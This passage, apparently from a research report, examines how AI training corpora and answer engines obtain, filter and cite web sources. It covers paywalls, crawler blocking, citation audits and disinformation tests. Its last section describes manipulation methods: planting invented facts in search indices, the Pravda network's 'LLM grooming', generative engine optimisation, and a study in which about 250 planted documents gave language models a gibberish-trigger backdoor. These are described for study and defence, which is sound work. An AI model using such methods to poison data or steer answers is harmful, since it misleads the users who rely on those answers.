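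Metered payment could in principle include sites too small to negotiate, but the sums are tiny. Exa, a company that crawls the web and sells the results, charges $1 for 1,000 pages of full text. Even if Exa passed on the full price, the Essex clinic would earn a tenth of a cent each time someone bought its mastitis page. No developer would pay a lawyer to draft a contract for that page, so the clinic's realistic choice is to let crawlers take it for free or keep them out.

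### The dispute over paywalled articles

Publishers can sell access to their articles only if they can also withhold it. In November 2025 the journalist Alex Reisner alleged in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl was supplying AI developers with paywalled articles. Many news sites send the whole article to the reader's browser, along with a script that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's crawler does not run the script, so it saves the full text. Reisner also reported that articles were still in the archive after Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing them.

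Common Crawl denied lying to publishers and said its crawler collects only publicly accessible pages, without logging in or evading access restrictions. The two accounts of the paywall are compatible, because the sites sent the article text to anyone who requested the page but did not mean to give it away. A publisher can prevent this by checking for a subscription before sending the article, though this does not affect copies already in the archive.

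### Spirit Airlines' internal records

Some licensors are no longer in business. In August 2026, Google won the bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' data with a $10 million bid. The data included about 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, along with other records, so the price was less than two cents a message. Klonick and DiResta point out that no working company would hand over its staff's email, so models may disproportionately learn how businesses operate from ones that failed. They also note that nobody outside Google knows how much weight Google would give such material.

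The flight attendants' union objected to the sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google, and 121 members of Congress criticised it. Google then agreed to exclude health records, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary files and identity documents, and not to try to identify anyone in the data. An assessor chosen together with the union will check that the remaining records are anonymous. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*).

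The objection concerned only privacy, but it worked better than most of the appeals in this history because the employees had a union and a judge had to approve the sale.

### Libraries and archives

Archives hold letters, oral histories and community records that people gave them on particular terms, often long before anyone could have foreseen AI training. Leo Lo, the University of Virginia's head librarian, argues in *Memory Without Origin* (Lo, 2026) that this makes training different from reading. If a community withdraws its consent, an archivist can close a file to readers but can't remove what a model has learned from it.

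The university's protocol therefore says that archives should, by default, decline training requests unless they can keep track of where the knowledge came from. It permits retrieval systems, which can cite an item and later remove it, and leaves people free to read and quote the material. Lo also warns against offers to digitise a collection in exchange for training rights, because the company keeps those rights after the archive's one-time backlog is cleared.

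Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101* replies that libraries should not restrict access to a collection based on the technology a user plans to use. No current method can reliably trace a model's answer through its parameters to a single document, so requiring such tracing amounts to a ban. The protocol also claims a "Right to Stop", which would let an archive demand that a developer destroy a model. The essay points out that archives do not ask historians to destroy books the archives come to dislike. It adds that companies with legal departments can negotiate such terms, but small research groups will give up.

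Lo accepts that current technology cannot meet the standard but defends it, arguing that training is irreversible. That is a good reason for caution with an oral history recorded in confidence, but a weaker one for material that anyone can already download, since crawlers may have copied it years ago. The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Authors Alliance accepts restrictions on specific sensitive records, and Lo limits his argument to collections that are sensitive, bound by donors' terms or linked to communities.

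Rights holders can also force a library to restrict how its collection is used. The Authors Alliance essay originally accused the KB, the national library of the Netherlands, of refusing commercial AI developers material that it gave to GPT-NL, a government-backed Dutch language model. A correction says that the KB gives GPT-NL only public-domain works. The KB restricts commercial use of copyrighted works, apparently because publishers and royalty-collecting societies demanded it.

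The more immediate problem is that crawlers overload library websites. Librarians at the University of North Carolina tried one defence after another while disguised crawlers kept changing addresses. Authors Alliance prefers the Wikimedia Foundation's approach of selling a structured feed to companies such as Amazon and Microsoft while keeping Wikipedia free.

*A Framework for Books and AI in the Public Interest* (Cohen, 2026) describes another proposal, which Cohen wrote with the director of Authors Alliance and others, for libraries to build a shared collection of digitised books for academic and non-profit AI. The plan includes identity checks and measures against copyright infringement, so even advocates of open access expect to keep some control.

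### Which sources withdraw and which remain

Reliable news outlets refuse AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared the two groups using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of reputable outlets barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. The reputable share had been 23 per cent in September 2023.

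Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the same website's ratings to see who blocked GPTBot in 2025.

| Outlets | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual rating | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual rating | 8.4% |
| Low factual rating | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Suppose a crawl once held equal amounts of text from outlets with high and low factual ratings. If these refusals removed text in the same proportions, 44.6 per cent of the first half and 96.3 per cent of the second would remain. The reliable outlets' share would fall from 50 per cent to

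44.6 / (44.6 + 96.3) ≈ 32 per cent.

The real loss may be smaller, because robots.txt shows only part of the blocking. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues visited sites under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8 per cent of reputable outlets and 25.6 per cent of misinformation sites blocked them. Under an older Anthropic name, the figures were 18.0 and 10.2 per cent. Some misinformation sites evidently block crawlers that their robots.txt files allow.

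The political gap in blocking appears to be new. In September 2022, sites with politically mixed audiences and sites with strongly partisan audiences blocked Common Crawl at about the same rate, 2.6 and 3.0 per cent. By 2025, 18.5 per cent of the mixed sites blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7 per cent of the partisan sites on each side.

Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb's text from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent. The share from strongly partisan sites, presumably counting only sites with a known political leaning, rose from 27.7 to 31.0 per cent. These changes are what one would expect from blocking, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused them. The size of the partisan growth is uncertain because they give much larger figures for it elsewhere in the paper.

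A developer would not have noticed any of this from FineWeb-Edu's quality score. The share of FineWeb that scored high enough for inclusion in FineWeb-Edu averaged 8.3 per cent before 2022 and 9.7 per cent afterwards.

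## Which sources answer engines retrieve and cite, 2023 to 2026

A site that admits every crawler still has to compete to be retrieved and cited each time someone asks a question. If a breastfeeding mother asks an answer engine which antibiotic she can take for mastitis, the system has to determine whether to search at all, write the queries, run them against an index, choose passages from the results and compose an answer with citations. Outsiders know roughly what happens at each step, but little about how the companies have set it up.

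### From a question to a citation

Answer engines handle many questions without searching the web, and a web page can then affect the answer only through what the model learned in training. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT did not search for most of its answers to free users who had not logged in. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Google showed an AI Overview, a summary above its ordinary results, for 51.5 per cent of a sample of real queries.

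When an answer engine searches, it first turns the user's question into one or more queries. Google publicly describes this "fan-out", but outsiders have to infer what the queries contain. Seer Interactive's *The Proof* reports that ChatGPT 5.5 had begun putting many brand names into its background searches. This probably favours organisations the model can already name, since a search that names the National Health Service is unlikely to turn up a two-doctor clinic.

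The queries go to the company's own index, a rented one or both. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode use Google's own index and ranking systems. GSQi's *When "Mt. AI" crumbles, ChatGPT can follow [Case Study]* shows how a site became less visible in both features after Google penalised it for mass-producing pages. OpenAI runs a search crawler and also buys results from outside suppliers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained*. How much it relies on each is unknown.

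A search usually returns more text than the model needs, so many systems rerank the results. A second program scores how well each passage fits the question and sends the best ones to the model. Outsiders can't see these scores and can only compare the system's inputs with its outputs. Most of what ChatGPT retrieves does not appear in its final answers.

Even a cited page may not have shaped the answer. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extracts from search results and asked it to rank products and services. On average, 16 per cent of the names in its rankings appeared in none of the extracts. Shuffling the extracts, which should not affect the rankings, moved well-known names by an average of 2.3 places and obscure ones by 4.2. When the team told the model to use only the extracts, shuffling moved well-known names by 1.5 places and obscure ones by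 0.5.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model relies heavily on its training for famous brands. Rankings that shift by 2.3 places in a top ten are not very stable, but the missing names are good evidence that training affects answers even when the model has search results. Choices dataset builders made years earlier can therefore influence an answer that cites only current pages.

### Yang's audit of news citations

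In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analysed 24,069 conversations from Search Arena, a website where people put a question to two AI search systems and choose the better answer. Most earlier audits of AI search used questions written by researchers and tested only one or a few systems. Between March and May 2025, twelve models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity cited 83,533 sites a total of 366,087 times. Yang matched the sites against a long list of news outlets and found that 9 per cent of the citations went to news.

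| News citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share going to the top 20 outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Share left-leaning | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Share right-leaning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Share high-quality | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

OpenAI's models gave 22.8 per cent of their news citations to Reuters and 12.2 per cent to the Associated Press. Licensing may explain some of their citation patterns, though Yang did not test this. *Le Monde*, which allows OpenAI's crawlers but not other popular AI crawlers, was in OpenAI's top 20 but not in either of the other two companies'.

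The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 when every outlet receives the same number of citations to 1 when a single outlet receives practically all of them. For U outlets, where outlet i has xᵢ citations and the average is x̄,

G = (1 / 2U²x̄) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

Perplexity has a higher Gini index than Google even though its top 20 outlets take a smaller share of citations, because it also cites hundreds of outlets once or twice. If an engine cites four outlets ten times each, the index is 0. If it then cites four more outlets once each, the original four's share falls from 100 to 91 per cent, but the index rises to 0.41. An engine that cites a wider range of sources can therefore have a higher index, so the top-20 share is a better measure of how far a few outlets dominate.

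### How the ratings work, and why people dispute them

Yang's political scores come from a panel of more than 1.5 million Twitter users whom researchers matched to US voter records. A site scores close to −1 if mostly Democrats share it and close to +1 if mostly Republicans do. Yang counts sites below −0.33 as left-leaning and sites above +0.33 as right-leaning.

The score reflects an outlet's American audience on Twitter rather than what the outlet publishes, so it gives odd results for foreign outlets. The Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC both count as left-leaning, alongside *The Atlantic*.

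The quality score combines ratings from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and three other lists into one number between 0 and 1, and Yang uses 0.5 as the cutoff. Principal component analysis finds the weighted mix that best captures what the lists have in common. This can reduce the effect of one list's quirks but can't correct a mistake that all the lists share. About a fifth of the news citations went to outlets with no score, including Sina.

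The two scores are also hard to separate. If raters give conservative outlets lower marks, an engine that favours highly rated sites will lean left. Whether that lean is bias or accuracy depends on whether the raters are right, which their critics dispute.

Yang calls the pattern a "pronounced liberal bias", although most citations went to centrist outlets. The near-absence of right-leaning outlets is the stronger finding. Crawler blocking can't easily explain it, since right-leaning outlets block GPTBot less often than left-leaning ones. The topic and purpose of the questions don't seem to explain it either, because the gap remained after Yang adjusted for them. The gap may not be new, since earlier audits found that Google's ordinary results lean left, and in one experiment that Yang cites, an AI search tool leaned slightly less to the left than Google News.

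Users did not seem to care. Yang took 1,534 contests in which both answers cited news and the user chose a winner, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(x_A − x_B))),

where x_A and x_B describe the two answers and β gives the weight of each feature. Longer answers won more often. The political leaning and quality of the cited outlets had no statistically significant effect, though a sample of this size could miss a small one. A company that tunes its engine to please users therefore has little reason to improve its choice of news sources.

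### Famous outlets and obscure sites

Grossman and colleagues seem to contradict Yang. In December 2025 they ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and looked up how popular each source was.

| Sources among the 1,000 most popular sites | Google Search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| First source listed | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

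Both findings can be true because Yang looked only at news and did not compare the engines with ordinary search. If 90 of an engine's 1,000 citations are to news outlets, and 35 per cent of those are to Reuters and the Associated Press, the two agencies receive about 32 citations. The other 910 can go to little-known sites. Grossman and colleagues also did not test OpenAI's models, which relied most heavily on a few outlets in Yang's data.

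This could benefit a small clinic, but it could also benefit a low-quality site, since the AI products were also less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational institutions. ChatGPT may have since started citing such institutions more. Southern reported that government health sites, research sites and regulators were rising in its US citation rankings by October 2026. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025) ranked PubMed fifth and PubMed Central sixth. The National Library of Medicine's consultants, who choose journals for doctors and researchers, now also influence what ChatGPT can cite to other users.

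The lists of sources have little in common. AI Overviews and Google Search had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.18, and AI Overviews and Gemini only 0.11, although Google runs all three. For comparison, two lists of nine pages that share three have a similarity of 3/15, or 0.2. Chen and colleagues compared the sites that AI systems cited with those in Google's top ten for 1,000 requests to rank consumer products and services. The average overlap ranged from 4 per cent for GPT-4o to 15 per cent for Perplexity.

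Site owners can block Google-Extended in robots.txt to keep their pages out of Gemini's training and answers. These blocks worked for Gemini, which never cited 21 popular publishers that had opted out, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*. Google says opting out does not affect AI Overviews, but Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely than ordinary search to cite sites that had opted out, even after allowing for popularity and subject. This association does not prove cause, but it gives publishers reason to worry about opting out.

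### Unstable and unreliable choices

The same question can bring up different sources a minute later. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice and measured the similarity between the two sets of sources as 0.78 for Google Search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Trivial edits to a query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", made the AI Overviews results vary more. The clinic's owner could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a single search that doesn't show the page.

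For questions about US politicians, 15.0 per cent of Gemini's rated sources had medium or low credibility according to Media Bias/Fact Check, compared with 11.4 per cent for AI Overviews and 10.6 per cent for ordinary search. Very few were in the lowest class, but a single bad source can still lead to a false answer. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua had taken place, a claim that Paul had won appeared in an AI Overview. Of the several pages cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained that claim.

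AI Overviews may also favour text that other AI systems wrote. In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that, for queries on subjects such as health and money, AI Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank. The result depends on how well the researchers could tell the two apart, which is difficult when the prose is polished.

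Researchers often audit answer engines through a model's API, the interface for programmers, because it is easier to automate than the public product. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports that the API's citations matched ChatGPT's more closely by site than by exact page. API-based audits are therefore more reliable for showing which outlets an engine prefers than which articles it cites.

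### Reddit's two falls

In early August 2025 ChatGPT cited Reddit in nearly 60 per cent of the answers that the marketing-software company Semrush tracked. By mid-September Reddit's figure was about 10 per cent, and Wikipedia's had fallen from 55 to under 20 per cent, according to Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025). Reddit's share price fell by more than 10 per cent as investors tried to work out what had happened.

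Many analysts blamed the fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit on Google, which around 11 September had stopped letting automated tools request 100 search results at once. If OpenAI's suppliers had relied on this, they could no longer easily reach the lower results, where Reddit threads often appear. Sergei Rogulin of Semrush doubted that this was the main cause, because only 34 per cent of Reddit's Google rankings were between positions 21 and 100. Losing all of those would not reduce citations by more than 80 per cent unless ChatGPT had drawn on the lower results unusually often. Rogulin thought OpenAI had deliberately reduced its dependence on a few sites, but he had no direct evidence for that either.

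Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell faster the second time. Promptwatch, which tracks AI answers for marketers, found that Reddit averaged 3.83 per cent of ChatGPT's search citations from 18 July to 7 August 2026. The share fell to about 2.5 per cent on 8 August, dropped below 1 per cent on 14 August and averaged 0.52 per cent over the next few days. Over the same period, Reddit's citations fell by 31 per cent in Google's AI Mode and 11 per cent in AI Overviews, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026).

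ChatGPT's searches had also changed on 8 August. The average number of searches per answer rose from 1.08 to 1.83, and the share restricted to a single website rose from 0.37 to 16.8 per cent, so restricted searches increased from about 0.4 to 31 per 100 answers. In *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale* (Willison, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison links the change to the release of GPT-5.6 and considers Promptwatch's data a credible hint of design changes that are otherwise invisible.

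The new searches can't account for the whole fall. Search Engine Journal points out that the sharper drop came six days later. Unrestricted searches also rose, from about 1.08 to 1.52 per answer, so if every search produced the same number of citations and none of the restricted ones led to Reddit, Reddit's share would have fallen by only about 17 per cent.

Another possibility is that OpenAI was acting against pages designed to win citations. The agency 97th Floor relays data showing that citations of "10 best" lists fell by about half around the release of GPT-5.6, and citations of comparison pages by about a third. Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its own data collection. According to the agency Something Inc., OpenAI told reporters that it sets no fixed level of visibility for any site and still cites Reddit, a statement compatible with every explanation except a complete ban.

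By November, Reddit was ChatGPT's second most-cited site in Ong's ranking, after Wikipedia, with 6.2 per cent of citations to the top 50 sites. Either Reddit had recovered or the two trackers measure different things. Ong's percentages would be larger than Promptwatch's even if both used the same data, because Ong's leave out every citation outside the top 50.

OpenAI has a licensing deal with Reddit, yet ChatGPT's citations of Reddit fell in August, so paying for a source evidently doesn't commit an AI company to citing it at a steady rate. Reddit said the fall had "no meaningful impact" on its business because AI products send it little traffic. Suganthan, in *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model*, adds that losing a citation does not remove what a model may have learned from Reddit. Reddit users' opinions could therefore still shape an answer that doesn't link to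 Reddit.

### Publishers and model updates

*ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, November 2026) reported that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by 90 per cent in the worst case while their Google rankings held steady. This counts against the hypothesis in *Are Citations in AI Search Affected by Google Organic Visibility Changes?* (Ray) that citations in most AI systems follow a site's position in Google. The hypothesis may hold for Google's own AI products, but publishers can't rely on it for ChatGPT.

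Replacing the model can by itself change which sources an answer engine cites. When ChatGPT switched from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.5 on 23 May 2026, 47 per cent of citations in German-language answers shifted within 48 hours, according to the search-data company Sistrix. An engine can also cite sources less often overall. The share of Gemini's answers with citations fell from 99 per cent in February 2026 to 76 per cent in March, according to the agency Seer Interactive. These firms all sell advice or data about AI visibility, so they benefit when clients worry about sudden changes. But several have independently recorded abrupt shifts, and OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing its own figures.

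### Grokipedia

A source can also deteriorate while engines keep citing it. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, in October 2025. Readers could suggest corrections, which an AI system typically accepted or rejected within about three minutes. Klonick and DiResta report that the system stopped doing so on 24 April 2026, without any announcement. An analysis of more than 34,000 pages found no decision on a correction in over three months, and more than 13,000 suggestions were awaiting review. In late August, Grokipedia still described the actor Vincent Pastore as alive.

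By one outside estimate, AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times. Klonick and DiResta do not say when, so some of those citations may predate the freeze. Checking only a page's date would not necessarily reveal the problem. Chen and colleagues found that, for questions about cars, half the pages with dates that three AI systems cited were more than about five to seven months old, depending on the system, so a page from April would still have seemed relatively recent in August.

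### "Invisible source skew" and ordinary search updates

Klonick and DiResta use the Reddit and Grokipedia cases to argue that AI companies' routine decisions about which sources to retrieve, maintain or buy gradually change what the public reads, and that outsiders cannot see or contest these decisions. They call this "invisible source skew". Unlike deliberate attempts to plant material, it does not require anyone to intend harm.

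Search engines have made such decisions for decades. Google's core updates, which change how it evaluates sites, move many sites up or down at once, and Sistrix sees the same pattern in ChatGPT's model updates. Search systems have also long chosen different pages from one another. Grossman and colleagues found less agreement between Google and Bing (0.14) than between Google Search and AI Overviews (0.23), on a measure that gives more weight to the top results.

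Calling Reddit's second fall "invisible" is also an overstatement, because Promptwatch reported it four days after the sharpest drop. Outsiders could see the change but not its cause, and most users probably saw neither. Readers of a search results page can choose among the links, whereas an AI Overview combines its sources into one text and shows only three of them until the reader asks for more.

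The clearest difference from ordinary search is that site owners get less notice of changes. Google does not explain every site's rise or fall, but it announces its core updates, as it did on 10 November 2026, so an owner whose page drops that week has a likely cause to investigate. When a page disappears from ChatGPT, the owner may not know whether OpenAI changed the model, a supplier changed its results or the page itself has a fault. Rewriting the page immediately could be a mistake, because *AI Citations* (Southern, 2026) reports that most AI citations that disappear later return.

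## Attempts to plant material in corpora and indices, 2023 to 2026

Someone who wants AI systems to repeat a claim can try to plant it in a retrieval index or a training corpus. Planting a web page costs almost nothing, and its claim can appear in AI answers within a day, but the page loses its effect once it drops out of the search results. Planting material in a training corpus is slower and much less certain, but anything a model learns from it lasts until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

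### Two invented facts

Early in 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a made-up contest in South Dakota. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours, he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The trick took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Germain also invented traffic officers famous for hula-hooping, and his interviewer found two of them in an AI Overview during the interview.

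Germain didn't measure how often the trick fails, unlike Bohannon, who sent his fake paper to hundreds of journals. He also chose subjects with no competing pages. Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* then tried to take his title with a page about a later contest in Paris, but the answer still named Germain. By then, several blog posts and a BBC article had repeated his claim, and Germain thinks this coverage helped him even though the BBC article said the claim was false.

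Researchers call a subject with little reliable coverage a data void. An invented event starts as one because reporters normally haven't written about it.

### The Pravda network

Since April 2022 a group of websites known as the Pravda network has republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. By early 2025 it had about 150 sites, and the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that they published 3.6 million articles a year. The sites had few readers, and one English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project suspected that the operators were publishing for AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The low readership could also mean that an ordinary propaganda campaign had failed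 to find an audience.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells the data, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in a third of their answers, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Six of the ten accepted the premise of the question "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although the Ukrainian president had not banned Donald Trump's social network.

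About six weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate.

| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45 (15 claims, each put in three ways) | 13 (5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure ones) |
| Answers | 450 | 416 (each chatbot answered each prompt eight times) |
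| Counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers linking to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

The two teams found Pravda links at fairly similar rates, so most of the gap must come from how the chatbots handled the claims and how the researchers scored the answers. One third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a user trying to produce disinformation, some with instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for these prompts, so outsiders can't tell how often ordinary questions got bad answers.

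The scoring rules also differed. Alyukov and colleagues found that, of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without supporting its claim, a third presented the site as one source among "conflicting reports". They did not count these answers as failures, but NewsGuard might have. NewsGuard also withheld individual scores, so results for the four chatbots that appear in both studies cannot be compared.

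Timing may also have mattered, because NewsGuard's report had put corrections online that a chatbot could find when Alyukov and colleagues reused five of its prompts. In an informal test published in November by UTS (2025), an Australian university, ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the claims NewsGuard had tested as false and linked to fact-checkers.

Neither headline figure is a good estimate of the network's influence. At least 95 of the 151 answers that NewsGuard marked as misinformation contained no link to Pravda. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, but the others could have found the same claims in the state media that Pravda copies. The 5 per cent figure is based on only 13 questions.

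Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations of Pravda to data voids rather than grooming. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 14 came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts, 20 from the team's own prompts on obscure claims, and none from its prompts on widely debunked claims. They argue that a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material of every kind, but they concede that they can't rule out deliberate targeting.

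The two explanations overlap more than this suggests, because a propagandist who invents an event creates a data void and fills it at the same time, whether or not AI is the intended audience. The distinction matters more for the remedy, since reliable reporting can fill a void even if nobody can stop the propaganda.

Both studies are mainly evidence about retrieval. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit. The article was almost certainly too recent for the model to have learned it in training.

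### Follow-up tests in 2026

Later tests also produced very different rates. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and sanctioned by the EU and United States. All five cited the group favourably, according to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). The same month NPR and NewsGuard put neutral and leading questions to six popular chatbots for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

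| Test | Claims | Counted here | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien | 50 from the sanctioned group | Treating the claim as legitimate or endorsing it | 16.6% |
| NPR | 15 from Russia, China and Iran | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |
| GDI, Claude Sonnet 5 | Data voids | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% |
| GDI, Mistral Large | Data voids | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 71% |

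GDI's figures include answers that repeated a claim but warned the user about it, which is partly why they look alarming. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, or about 20 per cent of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48 per cent and about 34 per cent. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russian state media and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

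The Demos results may not reflect what most people see. OpenAI said the model tested had been retired and had been available only to developers. Google objected that the NPR questions were "rare" and not typical of normal use.

NPR also tested search engines, counting a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By a comparable standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most claims, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. The risk therefore depends a good deal on the product.

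### How much material a training corpus needs

The 2023 paper *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed that outsiders could alter some public datasets after their builders had checked them. Several large image datasets circulate as lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses had lapsed. The team estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the images in one such dataset. They did not plant harmful material, so the paper did not show what a large commercial model would have learned from it.

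In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how many planted documents it takes to make a language model produce gibberish in response to a rare phrase. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents linking the phrase to gibberish. About 250 documents were enough for models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. One hundred documents did not work reliably. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make larger models harder to poison.

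The researchers put the documents straight into the training text, so they did not test whether such pages would survive crawling and filtering. Ignoring deduplication, if planted pages did as well as average ones, about 5 per cent would get through *Olmo 3*'s filters and into its final mix. An attacker would then need to plant roughly 5,000 pages to get 250 through. The Pravda network publishes about 10,000 articles a day, though deduplication would remove many of them because they copy one another.

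Teaching a model a false belief is probably harder than making it produce gibberish. In the 2025 study, the rare phrase appeared only in the planted documents, so they had no competition, much like Germain's page. A false claim about a well-known event competes with accurate reports. The study did not show that 250 documents could overcome such reports, or that its result would hold for the largest commercial models. NPR reports research suggesting that including fact-checking articles in training data greatly improves models' answers.

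States that control their own media may not need to plant anything secretly. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom. Wikipedia could also carry propaganda into a corpus that excludes the original sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources.

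### The trade in optimising pages

Businesses have copied the methods of search marketing to influence AI answers, a practice they call generative engine optimisation. In an early controlled study, *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2023), Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote web pages in nine ways and measured how much of an AI system's answer drew on them. Adding quotations, statistics or references raised a page's visibility by up to about 40 per cent, while stuffing a page with keywords did little. Pages lower in the search results gained most. When the page in fifth place added references, its visibility more than doubled, while the top page lost about 30 per cent on average.

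The system had already retrieved these pages, so the experiment did not test whether rewriting helps a page get retrieved. The pages also compete for space in the same answer, so they cannot all gain at once. Rewriting could help a seller who makes up statistics as well as a small clinic that adds references.

Many companies publish a list of the best products and put their own first. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT used such a list about 44 per cent of the time when asked for the best of something. The method may be losing its value. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that 83 per cent of the AI answers using these pages did not mention the company that wrote them, so a company's list can be used to support an answer that recommends its rivals.

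In May 2026 Google extended its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Gizmodo reports that the definition had not previously mentioned AI. Google judges many practices by their purpose. The Essex clinic may cite a national guideline and set out its doses clearly, because this helps patients. It may not hide text from readers, pay for links to raise its ranking or generate a nearly identical page for every village in the county. A page called "The ten best clinics in Essex", with the clinic itself at the top, is harder to judge because it could be honest and its purpose is not visible on the page.

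Demos worries that states could use the same skills. Carl Miller, a co-author of its study, says marketing firms are building "at great speed" a capability that others could divert, though he does not accuse the firms of working for governments.

### What source lists and penalties can stop

A blocklist can remove known sites from search results without removing their claims from the answers. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 pairs of answers, with and without the list. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers agreeing with the false claim barely changed, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but NewsGuard had already warned that the Pravda network keeps adding new domains and that other sites carry the same stories.

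NewsGuard tested a model that used its ratings of 35,000 publishers and a database of false claims and corrections as filters. In NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025), the leading chatbots repeated Russian claims in 20 per cent of answers, while the model with both filters repeated none. NewsGuard sells both datasets and had already written the corrections the model received. The test is good evidence that corrections help once they exist, but it doesn't show how the filters would handle a claim too new to have a correction.

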